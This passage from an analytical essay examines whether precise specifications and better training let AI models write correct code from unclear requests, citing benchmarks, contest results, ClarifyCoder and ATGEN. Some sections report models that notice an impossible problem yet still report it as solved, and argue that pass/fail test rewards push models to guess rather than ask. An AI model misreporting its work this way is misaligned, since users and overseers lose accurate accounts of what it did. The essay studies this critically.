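With the default maximum, the program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, 40, 80 and 160, and then 5 minutes each time. The instruction "Wait longer after each failure, up to five minutes" would not specify the first delay or the rate of increase.

Even with this level of detail, Claude Code didn't produce a working program from the specification. Gonzalez had it build Symphony in Haskell, and the result had several bugs. After they were fixed, the program still made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code, and Gonzalez argues that adding more detail would only bring it closer to code.

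This was one attempt in one language, and the failure could have come from the model rather than the specification. Gonzalez's other example also suggests a problem with implementation. The standard for YAML, a format for configuration files, is extremely detailed and comes with tests, but most programs that read YAML still don't follow it fully. A more precise standard wouldn't fix that, since the programmers already had the right answers and didn't implement them.

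The essay's title is also too strong as a general rule. A specification can completely determine what a program does without describing how. For example, "Return the same numbers in ascending order" determines a sorting function's output for every list and is much shorter than an efficient sorting program, though other programs have no such short specification.

### Shared defaults and repeated revision

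"Read a JSON file" is a short request, but it brings in an entire published standard. What a person doesn't mention is informative too. İnan and colleagues describe an approach from the study of language that treats the speaker as cooperative, choosing words that give the listener the best chance of understanding. Suppose that 70% of people who want a list sorted want ascending order, and that 20% of them say so, while 90% of those who want descending order say so. If a request doesn't mention the order, the chance that the person wants ascending order is

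(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95%.

The word's absence raised the probability from 70% to 95%. This works only if the person and the model have similar ideas about what can be left unsaid.

Gonzalez compares an ever-growing specification to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story, which is as large as the empire it shows and therefore useless. M R and colleagues use the same story to argue nearly the opposite. They say a complete description of a picture might have to be as long as the picture's data, but people almost never need one because most details don't matter to them. The precision argument applies in full only to behaviour that somebody cares about, and most Symphony users presumably wouldn't care whether the first retry came after 10 seconds or 12.

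Brooker (2025), in *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, adds that people have always specified programs in natural language. For example, when a customer asks for a daily average, the programmer asks whether they want the mean or the median. In *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026), he argues that critics like Dijkstra overlook this process. He says few teams know all their requirements at the start, and development is partly a way to discover them, so a team should keep revising the specification as it sees what the software does. Brooker works on AI agents at Amazon, which sells a tool for this way of working. But Brooks, who had no such commercial interest, had already argued that clients can't completely specify a modern program before trying some versions of it.

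Syme (2025) goes further in *On Natural Language Programming*, arguing that well-written natural language is now enough to instruct computers. The first half of Dijkstra's prediction has certainly failed, since many people now use machines that accept English requests. The second half has held up better in the experiments on unclear requests. Brooker himself cites a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for keeping several computers in agreement, that came from an ambiguous English description. He expects programmers to keep using formal notation where exact answers matter.

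Revision corrects a mistake only if someone notices it. A manager who wanted the median but got the average may notice on the first day, when one huge order distorts the result. The overflow in Java's binary search went unnoticed for about nine years because hardly anyone had an array large enough to trigger it. Brooker acknowledges that it may not be obvious when another round of revision is needed. Someone therefore has to look for edge cases before they occur in use and decide what the program should do.

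The precision argument thus applies to any programmer, including one who can ask the client questions. A human contractor given a vague request needs the same decisions from the client as a model does. The contractor can ask for them over the course of the project, and shared defaults make many of them unnecessary, but the client still has to make the rest.

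## Whether better training removes the remaining failures

Missing requirements, undecidable questions and clients who haven't decided what they want would hinder any programmer. But models also fail when the specification settles the answer, or when they could have asked for clarification and didn't. Better training might remove those failures. Critics who expect them to last point out that models learn from existing code, which contains few examples of any particular edge case, and that training rewards models for finished programs but not for asking questions.

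### Rare cases and familiar patterns

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use contest results to make the rare-case argument. Their benchmark has 584 problems from Codeforces and other major contests, which olympiad medallists labelled by the skills each one needs. Models did well on problems that call for standard components, such as a segment tree (a data structure for answering questions about any stretch of a list), but much worse on problems that depend on a new observation. According to Zheng and colleagues, the patterns for the standard components appear word for word in the training data.

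The models also did badly on case work, where a solution has to treat several situations separately. All but one rated below 1500 on the Codeforces scale for these problems. Zheng and colleagues read the failed programs and found that overlooked edge cases were a prominent fault of every model.

The ratings account for how hard people find each problem, and human contestants performed more evenly across the categories, so the weakness was in the models. But nobody counted how often each pattern occurred in the training data, so the proposed cause is still a guess.

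Altering familiar problems is a more direct test. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method that turns problems from LiveCodeBench, which leading models mostly solve, into new ones. GPT-5.4 solved 94.8% of the original hard problems and 49.7% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. Some of the drop is expected because the method was meant to make the problems harder. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would need altered problems that human contestants find no harder than the originals.

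### From 0% to winning contests

In June 2025, all 20 models in LiveCodeBench Pro's main results scored 0% on its hard problems. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. According to the abstract, expert humans still excel at hard problems, and complex case analysis is among the models' weaknesses.

The zero is less remarkable than it looks. A contestant whose rating r equals a problem's difficulty d has a 50% chance of solving it, and the standard formula for such ratings extends this to

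chance of solving = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)).

The hard problems have difficulties above 3000, and o4-mini-high had a rating of 2116, so the formula gives it at most a 0.6% chance of solving each one. A person with the same rating would have about an even chance of solving none out of 100. The result therefore showed that the models were well below the level of these problems, but not that they faced a barrier that people don't. Edge cases don't explain the score of zero either, because the case-work problems had an average difficulty of 1713, well within the easy range.

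Later in 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI said a human team with that score would have come first.

OpenAI's models improved within a year at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual programming contest in Tokyo. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), they weren't good enough in 2025 to enter the division for exact algorithmic problems. In 2026, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* notes that the match was an exhibition and that OpenAI sponsored the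 event, though sponsorship can't explain how the system solved the two problems that no finalist did.

Small models whose makers publish the details show most clearly how much of this progress comes from training. NVIDIA built two models on the same pretrained base, so any difference between them comes from later training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first scored 3.5% and the second 27.6% on medium LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the second quarter of 2025.

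Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained the first of those models further. Its overall score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6% to 70.7% after training on 1.2 million worked solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Further training that rewarded passing automatic tests raised the score to 71.6%, slightly above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from imitating better reasoning.

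The highest LiveCodeBench Pro score in their comparison was 83.8%, by GLM 5.2. They don't break the scores down by difficulty, so we can't tell whether the model solved any hard problems. Difficulty in the original set had a mean of 1827 and a standard deviation of 822. If the distribution was roughly bell-shaped, only about 8% of the problems were hard, and a model could score 83.8% without solving any of them. The contest results are better evidence that AI systems can now solve very hard problems.

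Zheng and colleagues had also reported a pronounced weakness on interactive problems, in which a program has to request information from a judge and can make only a limited number of requests. One such problem is to find the third zero in a hidden list of eight zeros and ones by asking for the sums of stretches. Suppose the list is [1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0]:

1. The first four items add up to 2, so they include two zeros, and the third zero comes later.
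2. Items 5 and 6 add up to 1, so one of them is the third zero.
3. Item 5 on its own is 0, so it is the answer.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *InteractBench*, tested several models on the same 322 interactive problems. On the hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 9.2% of attempts and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, on 36.7%. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 2.4% to 10.4%. The top two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, had also drafted the benchmark's judging programs. This probably gave them little advantage, because each judge normally had to reproduce the official verdicts on 30 human submissions and reject 15 deliberately faulty ones.

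### What a contest supplies

A contest problem comes with a complete specification and an automatic judge, so contest results provide little evidence of how models handle unclear requests. The results also depend on feedback that a user can rarely provide.

Ficek and colleagues ran a larger system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. It scored 535.4 out of 600 in an unofficial, unsupervised run, and the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system used a method called GenCorrect. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, software picks ten that differ from each other, and the judge scores them. The model receives the scores and some of the earlier programs before the next round.

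On the 2025 problems, a more general version averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five, so the feedback raised its average from below the gold threshold of 438.3 to above it. The comparison with human contestants is fair because they can also submit 50 programs per problem.

Models have also improved at working on existing projects, when measured with sound tests. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% despite its many broken tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision with 642 tasks, leading models solve about 99%, and Claude Opus 5 fails four. Some of the rise comes from changes to the grading. The old grader could not install its hidden tests when the agent had edited one of the same files, and a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 had failed for this reason.

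### Why training can favour a guess

The usual way to teach a model to follow instructions is to show it pairs of requests p and good answers a, and to minimize

loss = − Σ log P(aₜ | earlier parts of a, p).

Each term in the training loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the next piece of the stored answer. If every request is clear and every answer is code, the model learns to respond with code, and its training includes no examples where a question is a good response. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models write code even from defective descriptions.

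Training with automatic tests can reinforce the habit of guessing instead of asking when a request is unclear. In the training that Ficek and colleagues describe, a program receives a reward of 1 if it gets full credit and 0 otherwise. A guess with probability p of passing therefore receives p on average, while a question receives 0, so guessing has a higher average reward than asking even when the guess has only a 1% chance of passing.

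The incentive changes if the model can ask a question, receive an answer and then write the program, with only a small penalty for asking. The model then scores higher by asking than by guessing, unless its guess is very likely to be right.

The reward does no harm on contest problems, where there is nothing to ask, but critics worry that the model will learn to answer unclear requests without asking questions. The training method may also fail to correct a shared misreading. It compares 16 attempts at each problem, and the model learns only if some pass and others fail. If all 16 follow the same wrong reading, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing, so semantic collapse could persist even after a lot of this training.

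A similar incentive might lead models to report success when they should object. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes this behaviour outside programming. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, rejected 22 of 30 flawed problems without being warned that they might be flawed, so it could detect most of the flaws. It also wrongly rejected 3 of 30 sound problems. If it reported the other eight flawed problems as solved, the incentive could be the reason, but it may also have failed to notice the flaws.

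### Teaching a model to ask

ClarifyCoder is an attempt to change the examples a model learns from. Wu and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They took 10,000 programming problems from a public collection called APPS.
2. Google's Gemini rewrote the problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.
3. Gemini compared each rewritten problem with the original and wrote questions that would recover what was lost.
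4. They trained DeepSeek Coder, a small model, on the resulting 29,896 pairs of defective problems and questions, and also tried mixing these with ordinary pairs of clear problems and code.

One test problem breaks off mid-sentence. The function should return True "if there are two distinct elements in the list that". DeepSeek Coder wrote a function that looks for repeated numbers. ClarifyCoder replied that the description seemed incomplete and asked what the function should return if there are two distinct elements. The question is slightly off, because the description already gives the return value and leaves out the condition, but a helpful user would probably supply the rest of the sentence.

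The table shows results on defective versions of HumanEval problems, and the last column gives results on the original problems. The first two columns of figures give shares of all the defective problems.

| Model | Asked a question | Asked a good question | pass@1 after any answers | pass@1, clear problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 24.1% | 21.3% | 42.0% | 73.6% |
| ClarifyCoder | 57.4% | 47.7% | 35.3% | 73.0% |
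| ClarifyCoder, loss computed on answers only | 63.6% | 51.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 76.2% |

Training made the model ask questions far more often without harming its code on clear problems. This is good evidence that the tendency not to ask is learned and can change. But the extra questions didn't lead to better programs on the defective problems, where pass@1 fell by 7 to 13 points and the model that never asked anything scored highest.

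The cause may be a gap in the training data. The examples pair a problem with either a question or a program, so the model never practises writing a program after its question has been answered. Memorisation may also play a part, since Wu and colleagues suspect that CodeQwen1.5 had seen the original problems. DeepSeek Coder asked almost no questions on contradictory problems, but its pass@1 on them was 67.1%, compared with 35.9% for ClarifyCoder. On incomplete problems, the two models scored almost the same.

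The size of the drop is uncertain because the scores seem to leave out some problems. ClarifyCoder's 23.71% on ambiguous problems matches 23 problems out of 97 but no whole number of problems out of 164. If the models were scored on different problems, that could explain part of the difference.

After training, ClarifyCoder also asked questions about problems from another collection. But both collections contain short problems that were deliberately damaged in the same ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether ClarifyCoder would detect the gaps in a real request. M R and colleagues got a better result with image descriptions, where training helped real users reach their goal with fewer questions.

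### Teaching a model to break programs

Training can also target the search for counterexamples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, trained a model to write tests by giving it faulty programs that became harder to break as it improved. In outline, one round works like this:

```python
x, y = tester(problem, faulty)            # an input and the output it should give
correct = (reference(x) == y)
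exposed = correct and faulty(x) != y
reward = correct + exposed + right_format
if exposed:                               # this fault was too easy to find
    for new in sample_programs(problem):
        if new(x) == y and fails_human_tests(new):
            faulty = new                  # still wrong, but passes the test
            break
```

The function that finds the numbers two lists share sometimes returns them out of order. A test with the inputs [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] and the output [2, 3] is correct but doesn't expose this fault, so it earns only the point for correctness. A test with [6, 8, 1] as both inputs and [1, 6, 8] as the output earns both points. If the model predicts the output [6, 8, 1] instead, the test earns neither, although its input would have exposed the fault.

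After a success, the software looks for another wrong program that passes the same test, such as one that fails only on empty lists. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the candidate programs as ordinary attempts at the problem. Li, Dai and colleagues preferred this to asking for deliberate bugs, which might not resemble real ones.

They tested the method on 911 faulty programs:

| Model | Correct output | Correct test that exposes the fault | The same, hardest third |
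|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 26.6% | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 41.2% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| Trained on a fixed set of faults | 71.6% | 34.0% | 18.4% |
| Trained with harder faults added | 74.4% | 37.0% | 21.1% |

Most of the gain came from training with a reward, and supplying harder faults added three points. On the hardest third, the trained model did only about as well as GPT-4-turbo. Li, Dai and colleagues chose that third based on the untrained model's failures, so results on it also exaggerate the improvement over the untrained model.

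The reward affected which step failed more than how often the whole task succeeded. In trials without the harder faults, one version of the reward gave credit for any input that exposed a fault, even if the predicted output was wrong. With that reward, the model found such inputs 62.6% of the time but predicted the right output 44.7% of the time. With the usual reward, it found them 47.1% of the time and predicted the right output 65.6% of the time. About 30% of tests had both a fault-exposing input and the right output under either reward. Inputs that break programs are often edge cases, for which the right output is also hard to work out.

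The tests helped choose among several candidate programs. On APPS problems, the chosen programs passed 35.0% of the time, compared with 30.7% when an earlier trained model wrote the tests and 38.3% when people did. But training and testing used the same two sources of problems, and GPT-4o-mini had written the original faulty programs for both. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the skill transfers to other models' mistakes or to whole applications.

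### Which abilities have improved

Most of the clearest evidence on trends comes from experiments that gave the same tasks to two related models, or to one model with different amounts of reasoning. The table compares results of this kind, including some from the earlier experiments:

| Ability | Older model or less reasoning | Newer model or more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solving hard interactive problems | 9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 37% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
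| Breaking wrong contest submissions | 24% (DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning) | 65% (with reasoning) |
| Completing 20 requests in a row | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 67% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Detecting mutants with its own tests | 31% (GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest effort) | 47% (highest effort) |
| Telling vague reports from full ones | 60% (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | 74% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| Asking key questions early (TKQR) | 0.12 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning) | 0.12 (with reasoning) |
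| Judging whether finished code is right | 52% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 51% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The figures for vague reports and finished code are averages of the success rates on the two types of item, so guessing would score 50%.

Models became much better at solving problems, breaking programs and completing long chains of work. In the last two comparisons, they did not improve at asking about gaps or reviewing finished code. This fits the incentive argument, because software can grade a contest program automatically, while a useful question is harder to reward. But each of these two results comes from a single pair of models, and the reviewers had unusually hard cases to judge. Claude Sonnet 4 was also much better than its predecessor at noticing that a report was vague, so the ability to detect gaps can improve.

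A newer version isn't always better, even at solving problems. On 25 engineering problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved every problem that Claude Sonnet 5 had solved, plus 11 that Claude Sonnet 5 had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 solved none of the problems that Claude Opus 5 had missed, and failed two that Claude Opus 5 had solved.

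Other pairs of results can't be read as trends because they aren't directly comparable. These include the scores from REFUTE and CodeHacker, and those from SWE-Bench Pro and its repaired version. The ClarifyCodeBench results for older and newer models use different measures, so they can't show whether models got better at asking clarifying questions.

Even a clear improvement can leave many failures in long chains of requests. Claude Opus 5.5 still fails at least one request in 44% of 20-request chains. If all requests were equally hard, its failure rate per request would have to fall to about one-eleventh of its current level for 95% of chains to have no failures.
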